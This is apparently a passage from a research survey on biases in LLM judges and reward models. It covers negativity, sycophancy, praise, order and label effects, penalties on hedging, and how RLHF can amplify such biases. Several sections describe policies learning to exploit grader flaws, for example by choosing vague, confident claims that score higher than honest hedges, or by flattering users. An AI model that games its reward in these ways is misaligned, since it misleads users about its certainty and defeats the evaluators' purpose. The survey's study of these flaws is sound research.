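A preference for the word "no" could produce much the same result. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the information to answer a question. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separated the word from its meaning by swapping the labels. Models classified 23.2% of texts as positive when "yes" meant positive, and 59.3% when "no" did.

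A judge asked "Is this proof good?" may seem to weigh criticism heavily when it is only biased toward answering "no". Asking "Is this proof bad?" as well would reveal the difference, because a judge with that bias would tend to answer "no" to both questions.

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) had models read several reviews of a paper and write an overall recommendation, a task closer to scoring a mixed evaluation. The models relied heavily on the reviewers' numerical ratings, especially strong rejections, and often neglected the details in the reviews. That could be a negativity bias, but a strong rejection may also deserve more attention than a mildly favourable rating. A fair test would compare strong rejections with equally strong recommendations to accept.

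### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

When the text being scored is feedback, graders may also reward it for agreeing with the user, which is a form of sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether a model's feedback follows the user's opinion. The model comments on the same text after the user says they like it or dislike it, and more favourable comments in the first case show that it does. They also found that preference data favours responses that match the user's views. A grader that has learned this preference doesn't always favour praise, because it would reward harsh comments when the user dislikes the text.

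Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model that shows how much sycophancy contributes to a score. They started from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and turned it into 329 separate criteria. They used 89 of these in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

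$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{89} x_{89}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. To estimate the weights, the researchers had a language model rank responses using the constitution as a guide, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings.

The weight on sycophancy differed across the three models. It was positive for Gemma 3, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy, close to zero for Qwen3, and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight means that Gemma tended to rank sycophantic responses higher than others with the same scores on the remaining criteria. The weight could reflect some related quality that the criteria miss, so it doesn't show that sycophancy itself caused the higher rankings.

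Sycophancy is hard to score from a single response because praise may be sincere. The grader therefore also saw new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed. The comparison is useful for mixed evaluations too, because it distinguishes a favourable judgement from one that depends on what the user wants to hear.

Gaebler and colleagues also scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate criteria, which allows a reward model to penalize both extremes and favour feedback between them. On a single scale from harsh to soft, any nonzero weight would reward moving further towards one end.

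### Acknowledgement and tone in feedback to students

Teachers usually want feedback to recognise what a student got right as well as what went wrong. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, tested whether a model judge can recognise both. They collected 360 comments on 90 answers from a beginners' programming course. Teaching assistants wrote 270 of the comments, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote the other 90. Three of the researchers and o1 then scored every comment from 0 to 2 on five criteria.

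The table shows how closely the raters' scores agreed on three of the criteria. A Cohen's kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each range covers three pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Between researchers | Between researchers and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Identifies what is wrong | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
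| Uses a conversational tone | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |

The model judge agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, but the gap was similar for acknowledgement and criticism, so the judge doesn't seem to have had a particular problem with praise. The low kappa values for tone are misleading because kappa gives little credit for agreement when nearly all the scores are alike. Almost every comment received full marks for tone, so raters gave the same score more than 90% of the time.

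The judge also favored its own feedback. It gave the teaching assistants' comments lower acknowledgement scores than the researchers did, and its own comments higher ones. A developer comparing praise in human and model feedback could mistake this preference for a difference in quality.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compares the comments that three commercial models and human instructors wrote when grading the same 3,041 answers to computer science questions. On answers that the instructors graded 0 to 2 out of 10, 47% to 57% of the models' comments contained praise, compared with 22.6% of the instructors'. The instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments on these answers, and the models did so in 5% to 7%.

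The instructors' tone also became more positive as the answers improved, rising from −0.07 for the weakest to +0.45 for the strongest on a scale from −1 to +1. The models' tone was between +0.17 and +0.26 for the weakest answers and changed little for better ones. Tone was measured with word lists and phrase patterns, which may match a model's standard phrases more easily than a teacher's, so the exact differences are uncertain.

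DeepSeek's model included praise in 83.5% of its comments, compared with 63.7% of the instructors', yet its grades were 0.55 points lower than theirs on average. A second grader that saw only the comments might therefore overestimate the weaker answers. It should give the models' praise less weight than a teacher's, because the models praise so often.

A developer might try to control the balance between praise and criticism by having a judge score several criteria separately and then weighting the scores. This works only if the scores vary independently. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the models' scores for accuracy, reasoning and terminology had correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. If scores for praise and criticism were as closely correlated, changing their weights would hardly change which response ranked first.

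### Softened criticism and praise around criticism

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* comes closest to a direct test of mixed feedback. The study used replies to people who had described a conflict online and asked whether they were in the wrong. Every reply said they were. A language model rewrote each reply to acknowledge the person's view, hedge more and use more positive language. The rewrites were meant to keep the verdict, and 97.9% did.

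The rewritten replies scored higher on automated measures of sycophancy, which count signs such as validation, indirectness and positivity. A developer who penalized those signs would also discourage polite criticism.

In an experiment with 200 participants, people rated softened versions of human commenters' replies 1.50 points higher in quality than the originals on a seven-point scale. For replies by language models, which were already gentler, the difference was only 0.13 points. Participants also thought the person being criticized would be more likely to listen to the softer reply. The results were similar among participants who agreed that this person was in the wrong, so sympathy for the person doesn't explain the preference.

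The rewriting changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much praise contributes, and acknowledging someone's view isn't the same as praising what they did. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat every preference for softened criticism as a bias. A grader scoring the reply as feedback could fairly reward it for making the criticism easier to accept.

Nobody seems to have tested how graders score the "feedback sandwich", in which a piece of criticism comes between two pieces of praise. A useful comparison would include four versions of the same feedback, with two favourable sentences (P), one criticism (N) and neutral sentences of the same length (F):

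| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| P N P | Praise on both sides |
| P P N | Same content, criticism last |
| N P P | Same content, criticism first |
| F N F | Same criticism, no praise |

Comparing the first three versions would show whether the order matters, and comparing the first with the last would show what the praise adds. When a grader scores the feedback, the effect of the praise should depend on whether it is accurate and useful.

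Two existing rubrics distinguish specific, accurate praise from empty praise. Chen and colleagues give two points for acknowledging something important that the student got right, one for a vague "Good job" and none for unwarranted praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) gives the top score on its five-point scale only to feedback whose praise, if any, is specific and proportionate to the work. Under either rubric, empty compliments around a criticism should score lower than one accurate sentence about what the student did well.

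## The order of candidates, criteria and score options

A judge that compares two responses is given one of them first, and it may favour one position over the other. This bias matters most when the responses are close in quality, as a qualified response and its alternative often are. "The capital is Paris" and "I think the capital is Paris" give the same answer, and the two "but" sentences about the proof state the same facts. A bias too small to make a bad answer beat a good one can still decide which response wins in pairs like these.

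### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only one extra term to describe this. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version that goes back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. If the first response has score $s_1$ and the second has score $s_2$, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = s_1 - s_2 + b$$

The left side is the log-odds that the first response wins. The constant $b$ is the judge's order term, which is positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second.

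Suppose that $b$ is 0.5. Between two equally good responses, the first wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the first response is better by 2, it wins 92% of the time instead of 88%. The same constant therefore adds 12 percentage points when the responses are equally good but only four when the first is clearly better.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shi and others that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between two responses but not on their difference in length.

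An order term can also hide or exaggerate the effect of wording. In the EMBER benchmark, a hedge on the correct answer divided Llama-3-70B's odds of choosing it by about 3, which lowers the log-odds by 1.1. Suppose that another judge has the same dislike of hedges and an order term of −1.1, and that it compares a plain and a hedged version of one answer:

| Position of the hedged answer | Log-odds that it wins | Chance that it wins |
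|---|---|---|
| First | −2.2 | 10% |
| Second | 0 | 50% |
| Either, if the judge had no order effect | −1.1 | 25% |

The measured penalty for hedging would be zero if the hedged answer always came second and severe if it always came first. An order effect of this size is realistic, because GPT-4o-mini has shown one almost exactly as large.

### Order effects in recent judges

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. The table covers only the pairs where swapping the summaries changed the verdict.

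| Judge | Changed verdicts | Chose second both times | Chose first both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

These counts are enough for a rough estimate of each order term. Let $d$ be the quality difference in one order, so that it is $-d$ in the other. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance of choosing the first position both times, divided by the chance of choosing the second both times, is

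$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(-d+b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(d-b)} = e^{(d+b)+(-d+b)} = e^{2b}$$

The quality difference cancels out. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio is 27 to 273, which gives an order term of about −1.16. Zhang and colleagues fitted a fuller model that also used human ratings, and their estimate is −1.14 on the same scale.

Their estimate of the order term for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about −4.7, which means the second of two equally good summaries would win 99% of the time. The counts give −3.3, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from a ratio with only one case on one side.

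DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a slight preference for the second position, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position. Its order term is much smaller, about −0.2, but a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries if the pairs were independent.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports an order effect in the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini. The judge compared two strong answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Response A, which the paper describes as presented first, won most of the comparisons on 21 questions. When the judges graded the answers singly, they gave them nearly equal average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

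If both results are right, GPT-4o-mini favours the second position for news summaries and the first for general questions, so the direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. But the result for general questions is weak evidence about position. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the A responses itself, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own answers may explain part of the result. The paper also states that the order varied at random across the 50 comparisons, so it is unclear whether A's wins reflect where the responses appeared or which model wrote them.

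### The same judge on different tasks

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, November 2026) provides better evidence that the task matters. It tests three decision models, which return a choice and its probabilities instead of writing text. Each model compared 1,500 pairs of texts for each of three tasks: picking the funnier text, the more helpful response and the better summary.

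In most tests of position, the first response is also labeled "A" and the second "B", so a preference for the label can look like a preference for the position. Agrawal and Mamidi separated the two with four versions of each pair: the original, one with the positions swapped, one with the labels swapped, and one with both swapped. The table shows how many percentage points a text's probability of being chosen rose when it was first instead of second, and when it was labeled "B" instead of "A".

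| Task | Change | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | First position | −2.3 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| Humour | Label B | +3.9 | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| Helpfulness | First position | −2.3 | −0.1 | −4.4 |
| Helpfulness | Label B | −1.6 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Summaries | First position | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Summaries | Label B | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |

Perplexity Decider favoured the first position for humour and the second for helpfulness by almost the same amount. Jev favoured the second position on all three tasks. Clef Flash had almost no position effect, but it preferred label A for humour and label B for summaries. If label A had always come first, these label preferences would have looked like a position bias that changed direction between tasks.

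These effects are modest, but they can change which text is chosen when two are nearly equal. With an order term of 0.5, moving one of two equal texts from second to first would raise its probability of being chosen by 24 percentage points. Jev was 8.7 percentage points less likely to choose a summary when it came first.

Three of the six judges in these two studies clearly favoured the second of two summaries, and none clearly favoured the first. Comparing summaries may encourage a preference for the second position, perhaps because the source text comes before both summaries and the second is nearest to the answer. This is a guess, and it would not explain why Clef Flash showed no effect.

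A judge can also be very consistent across repeated requests and still have an order effect. When Agrawal and Mamidi repeated identical requests, Perplexity Decider changed its choice in fewer than one pair in 1,000.

Other features of the request had larger effects than order did. In one test, a note stated that 80% of earlier readers preferred one text and 20% preferred the other. Swapping the figures changed Perplexity Decider's choice in 40% of the humour pairs. In another test, the models had to pick the more helpful response once and the less helpful response once. Clef Flash named the same response both times in 68% of pairs. It may have partly ignored the change in the question, so this result doesn't show that it weighed faults more heavily when looking for the worse response.

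### The order of options and criteria in a rubric

When a judge grades one response at a time, there are no candidates to order, but its prompt may still contain lists. Many rubrics describe each score from 1 to 5 on its own line, so the judge in effect answers a multiple-choice question.

When the scores are listed from 1 to 5, as they usually are, a preference for the last line looks the same as a preference for high scores. Xu and colleagues separated the two by rotating the list and its reverse, which gave ten orders in which every score appeared exactly twice in every position. Across these orders, a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

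One study tested six open models on four datasets. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, chose each close to 20% of the time.

Changing the number of options did not remove the bias. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

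When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, a criterion's position in the list can also change its score. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect of position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B.

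The order of criteria in a rubric could distort the scoring of mixed feedback. Chen and colleagues' rubric for comments on students' programs has one criterion for acknowledging what is right and another for identifying what is wrong. If a criterion's score depends on its place in the list, swapping these two could change how the same comment scores on praise and criticism. Nobody seems to have tested this with such criteria.

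The order of score options can also change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by their scores under the normal order of options and once by their average scores over the ten balanced orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

The top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, so bias in one direction can't explain all of the changes. Xu and colleagues attribute this judge's changes to variation between individual responses. Ties may also contribute, because several responses can easily receive the same whole-number score under a single order, and averaging over ten orders would then separate them.

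### Options inside the question

Ordinary reward models score each response separately, so they can't favour one because it comes before another. But a user's question can itself list possible answers, and their order could affect the scores. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "The answer is either 51, 53, 57 or 59" to each question and using each option alone as a response. They compared how often a reward model scored the correct option highest when it was listed first and when it was listed last.

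The table shows the difference in accuracy between the two positions, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

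DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the four newer ones were generally more accurate when it came first. The size of the effect varied greatly by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points in mathematics and none on BigBench, so testing it only on BigBench would have missed the effect.

All these questions have a definite answer, so any gap is a fault. The result also matters for mixed evaluations, because people often offer a choice of verdicts, as in "Is this proof acceptable, borderline or wrong?" A reward model that favours the first option might score "acceptable" higher than if the user had listed the verdicts in reverse. The order term implies that the effect should be largest for a proof that fits two of the verdicts about equally well, though Fein and colleagues did not test such cases.

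They tried to remove the effect with the repair they had used for hedging, but the results were mixed. DeBERTa's gap in mathematics fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but its gap on MMLU fell only from 19.1 to 18.2. Skywork-Llama-8B still had a gap of 19.1 points in mathematics, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap on MMLU grew from 3.3 to 5.5.

### Swapping the candidates

The usual remedy for position bias between candidates is to run each pair in both orders and average the results. The average correctly shows which candidate is preferred but understates how strongly. In the earlier example, the hedged answer won 10% of the time in first position and 50% in second, for an average of 30%. Without an order effect, it would have won 25% of the time.

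The distortion grows with the size of the order term. If a judge with an order term of −4.7 applied the same penalty to hedges, the hedged answer would win 0.3% of the time in first position and 97.3% in second. The average is 49%, so the judge would appear almost indifferent to hedging. Comparing averages can therefore make the judges with the strongest position bias appear to penalize hedges the least.

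Cai and colleagues make the general point that averaging the probabilities is different from removing the order term. To remove it, one has to work with the log-odds. If $\ell_1$ is the log-odds that the hedged answer wins in first position and $\ell_2$ is the log-odds that it wins in second, then

$$\text{preference} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

With log-odds of −2.2 and 0, both correctly come to −1.1. Many judges return a verdict without a probability, so researchers have to estimate the order term from a large number of pairs.

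Repeating the comparison in one order would not remove the position effect, because every trial would contain it. Repetition would only reduce random variation, making the majority verdict more certain but no fairer. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

### Estimating the order term

Not every pair has to appear in both orders. Suppose that a judge compares three chatbots, X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, and that the first one named always comes first. The log-odds for the three comparisons add up to

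$$(s_X - s_Y + b) + (s_Y - s_Z + b) + (s_Z - s_X + b) = 3b$$

The scores cancel, leaving the order term. This works when systems are ranked over many prompts, because the same systems are compared with each other repeatedly. A study of individual sentences usually still needs to test both orders.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, showing each pair in both orders, and found order effects that varied in size and direction. They then took the five judges most sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and discarded 95% of the comparisons in one of the two orders. Pooling the remaining judgments without regard to order gave much worse predictions of human preferences, while predictions from the model with an order term stayed about as good as before.

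Their model gives each judge a single order term, which may be too simple. Perplexity Decider's position effects on the three tasks average almost zero, so a single term for all three would suggest that order doesn't affect this judge. In simulations, Cai and colleagues let the order effect vary from pair to pair. As the variation increased, agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was still better than ignoring order. For a judge like Perplexity Decider, a separate order term for each task would be safer.

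Tests of close pairs should also let the judge declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge rates two responses as equal. A judge that picks the plain answer in 60% of forced choices may have a preference in every pair, split 60 to 40. It may just as well rate half of the pairs as ties, preferring the plain answer in 30% of all pairs and the other answer in 20%. The difference matters for a study of hedging, because a judge that uses plain wording only to break ties has a much milder preference than one that would choose a less accurate answer for its plain wording.

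### Reordering the rubric

Two candidates can be shown in only two orders, but five score options have 120 possible orders, so trying them all is impractical. The ten balanced orders are enough to cancel a bias toward any position, though they require ten judgments instead of one.

Xu and colleagues found that ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. In eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the balanced orders brought scores significantly closer to human ratings than repeating the normal order ten times did. Most of those eight involved judges with a strong position bias. Averaged over the judges, three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement from ten, five achieved 87%, and repeating the normal order ten times achieved 8%.

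Removing the bias doesn't guarantee better scores. In the other four combinations, the balanced orders made no clear difference, perhaps because the judges disagreed with people for reasons unrelated to position. Reordering the score options doesn't change the order of the criteria, so a prompt that asks for several scores needs a second set of orders for the criteria.

### Clause order after these corrections

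All of these remedies rearrange what surrounds a response without changing its wording, so they can't correct for the order of the clauses inside it.

Suppose a judge prefers "The exposition is hard to follow but the proof is correct" to "The proof is correct but the exposition is hard to follow" by 1 in log-odds, with an order term that adds 0.5 for whichever sentence comes first. The sentence that ends in praise wins 82% of the time in first position and 62% in second. Removing the order term gives 73%. The judge prefers the same sentence in both orders, so it passes the usual check for position bias, even though its whole preference might come from giving extra weight to the last clause.

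In the formula, the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ include the effect of clause order, so swapping the candidates cancels only $b$. Reordering a rubric does not remove the effect of clause order either, because the judge still reads the praise and the criticism in the same order every time.

A test of clause order therefore has to vary the order of the candidates as well. The "although" sentences can separate the effect of the last clause from the effect of the main clause, and the judge should see each pair of sentences in both orders. Testing both orders would have shown, for example, whether position bias caused Gemini 1.5 Flash's even split in Hämäläinen's forced choice.

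Outside such tests, a developer can't average scores across clause orders, because rearranging the clauses would change the response the grader was supposed to score.

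## What training on these scores reinforces

A reward model that slightly prefers plain answers could change how often a policy hedges after RLHF. Most tests of hedging measure only the scores. The few experiments that compare models before and after training have had mixed results.

### From raters' choices to reward scores

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues examined trained models, a reward model and the preference data used to train it. The data came from four public datasets of paired texts, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies. The table shows how often each kind of marker appeared.

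| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters disliked weakeners but did not favour strengtheners, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The preference against weakeners is small. If the two texts in a pair vary independently, raters prefer a text with a weakener to one without in about 47% of comparisons. The preference may be partly justified, since the hedged texts could have been worse in other ways.

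The OpenAssistant project had trained the reward model on these datasets. The researchers tested it with questions about the capitals of various countries, using openings such as "I think it's" as the responses. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements implies a 99.7% chance that the plain one wins. The raters' preference was far weaker, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated it. The comparison is loose, though, because the marker made up most or all of the response in the test but was usually only a few words of a longer text in the datasets.

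The reward model also scored strengthened statements well below plain ones, so it did not simply reward words of certainty. But rewarding plain statements still rewards apparent confidence, because plain statements can sound certain. In another experiment, 25 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer to a hard question about capitals and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with strengthened openings, and looked up about 90% of those with weakened openings.

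### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

These are measured differences between models, but their cause is less certain. The Llama chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the OpenAssistant reward model is not the one OpenAI or Meta used for training.

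Strengtheners became more common than weakeners even though neither the raters nor the reward model preferred them to plain text. The prompts may explain this. Most included a request for the model to express its certainty, which rules out a plain answer, and the reward model scored answers with strengtheners higher than those with weakeners. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained any marker. Preference training may therefore discourage doubt more than it encourages claims of certainty.

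Leng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing two models immediately before and after preference training, one with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and the other with DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards. In the researchers' own training runs, ordinary PPO also worsened calibration, although it generally improved accuracy.

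Lamparth and colleagues got a different result in a run that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalize hedging heavily. After 600 training steps, the policy's average stated confidence was 0.80, compared with 0.81 at the start, and its calibration had barely changed.

The two studies may disagree because they started from different kinds of models. Leng and colleagues began with models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, whereas Lamparth and colleagues used a finished chat model. That model was already overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 56% on the same questions, so it may have had less room to change. Their training run was also fairly short. Training a policy with a reward model that penalizes hedging does not necessarily make the policy state more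 confidence.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the drift penalty, whose weight is $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy takes the probability that the reference model gives each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare a hedged response with a plain one:

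$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hedged})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hedged})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{plain})} \times e^{(r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model hedges half the time, the hedged response scores 1 point lower, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^{-2}$, from 1 to about 0.135, so it hedges about 12% of the time (0.135/1.135).

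The table shows the same calculation for questions of different difficulty and for different values of $\beta$.

| Question | Hedging before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 77% | 55% | under 0.1% |
| Medium | 50% | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Easy | 10% | 4% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

With a moderate drift penalty, the policy still hedges more on hard questions than on easy ones, so its remaining hedges are informative. But it now answers almost half of the hard questions without a hedge. With a weak drift penalty, hedging almost disappears.

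Training could turn the raters' slight preference against hedging into a large effect. A 47% win rate for hedged answers corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12. If a reward model learned exactly that gap, a policy that started out hedging 50% of the time would end up hedging 44% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.5, but only 0.2% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the value in Lamparth and colleagues' run. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that contrast constructions could spread in the same way.

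These figures describe the best possible policy under the formula. They show which way training pushes and how far it could go, but real training may never get that far. In Lamparth and colleagues' run, $\beta$ was very low and the reward model penalized hedges, yet stated confidence did not rise.

If 30% of the example answers to a kind of question contain a hedge, a model fitted well by supervised fine-tuning learns to hedge about 30% of the time on such questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning instead keeps moving probability towards any output with even a slight advantage, until the model is almost certain to produce it. The paper discusses the probabilities of outputs rather than hedging words, but its argument applies to any feature that the reward consistently favours.

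### Why vague answers can score well

A policy that learns to avoid hedges may make firm, specific claims, or it may become vague. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders favour vagueness, along with length, list formatting, jargon and sycophancy.

For each feature, the researchers made 100 matched pairs. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, because comparing the first rewrite with the original would also have measured the effect of being rewritten. In one pair, the specific version said that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", while the vague version said that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

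Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three model judges. Across all five features, these models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. The reward models did worse than chance on vagueness and jargon, disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs. The model judges also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

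The vague answers often mention more benefits than the specific ones, so graders may be rewarding breadth. But nearly four fifths of the questions in the vagueness test were research questions written by people, and specific answers are especially important for those.

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon far more than people did in the matched pairs, which suggests that training exaggerated the raters' slight preference for it.

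The source of the reward models' preference for vagueness is less clear. Vagueness correlated with human choices about as much in the training data as in the matched pairs, where people were much less likely than the reward models to prefer vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less often because they are harder to prove wrong.

This could explain how a grader can penalize hedges while rewarding vagueness. Both protect a writer from being wrong, but a hedge openly admits doubt about a specific claim, while a vague statement makes a weaker claim in a confident tone. "Exercise supports health" expresses no doubt and is almost certainly true, so a grader that penalizes doubt and errors has no reason to mark it down.

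Suppose that a chatbot is commenting on a proof and thinks that step three may be wrong. A grader gives "Step three is wrong" 2 points if this is true and −2 if it is false, and subtracts 1 point for a hedge. It gives "The argument could be more rigorous" 1 point in either case. If the probability that step three is wrong is $p$, the expected scores are

$$\text{plain: } 4p - 2 \qquad \text{hedged: } 4p - 3 \qquad \text{vague: } 1$$

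The chatbot scores best by making the plain claim when $p$ is above 0.75 and the vague one otherwise. Hedging never earns the top score, even though "I think step three is wrong" would help the student more than a general remark about rigour. The numbers are invented, but a fixed deduction always makes the hedged claim score lower than the plain one.

This is an inference from scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, and the hedging and vagueness results come from different tests. To check it, someone could train policies with and without an added penalty for hedging and measure how specific their answers are.

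Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add the unwanted feature to the rejected response in training pairs where neither response had it. They then retrained the reward models on a mix of these altered pairs and ordinary ones, which reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

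But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured these features no more than people did, so the retraining made the models favour them too little. A developer should therefore compare a reward model with human choices before correcting it.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Even a well-targeted correction to the scores can have side effects once a policy trains on them. Lamparth and colleagues describe one, "reward bias substitution", in which a correction reduces the policy's use of one irrelevant feature but changes its use of another.

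They demonstrated this by adding a length penalty to the training run described earlier, subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran the training four times for each of three values of $\lambda$, where zero means no penalty. The policy then answered TriviaQA questions, which have no answer options, and stated the probability that each answer was right. It also took MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

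| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy on open questions. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, with the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 72% to 65%.

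These effects come from trained policies, and the runs without a penalty show that the penalty caused them. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at the highest penalty. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence.

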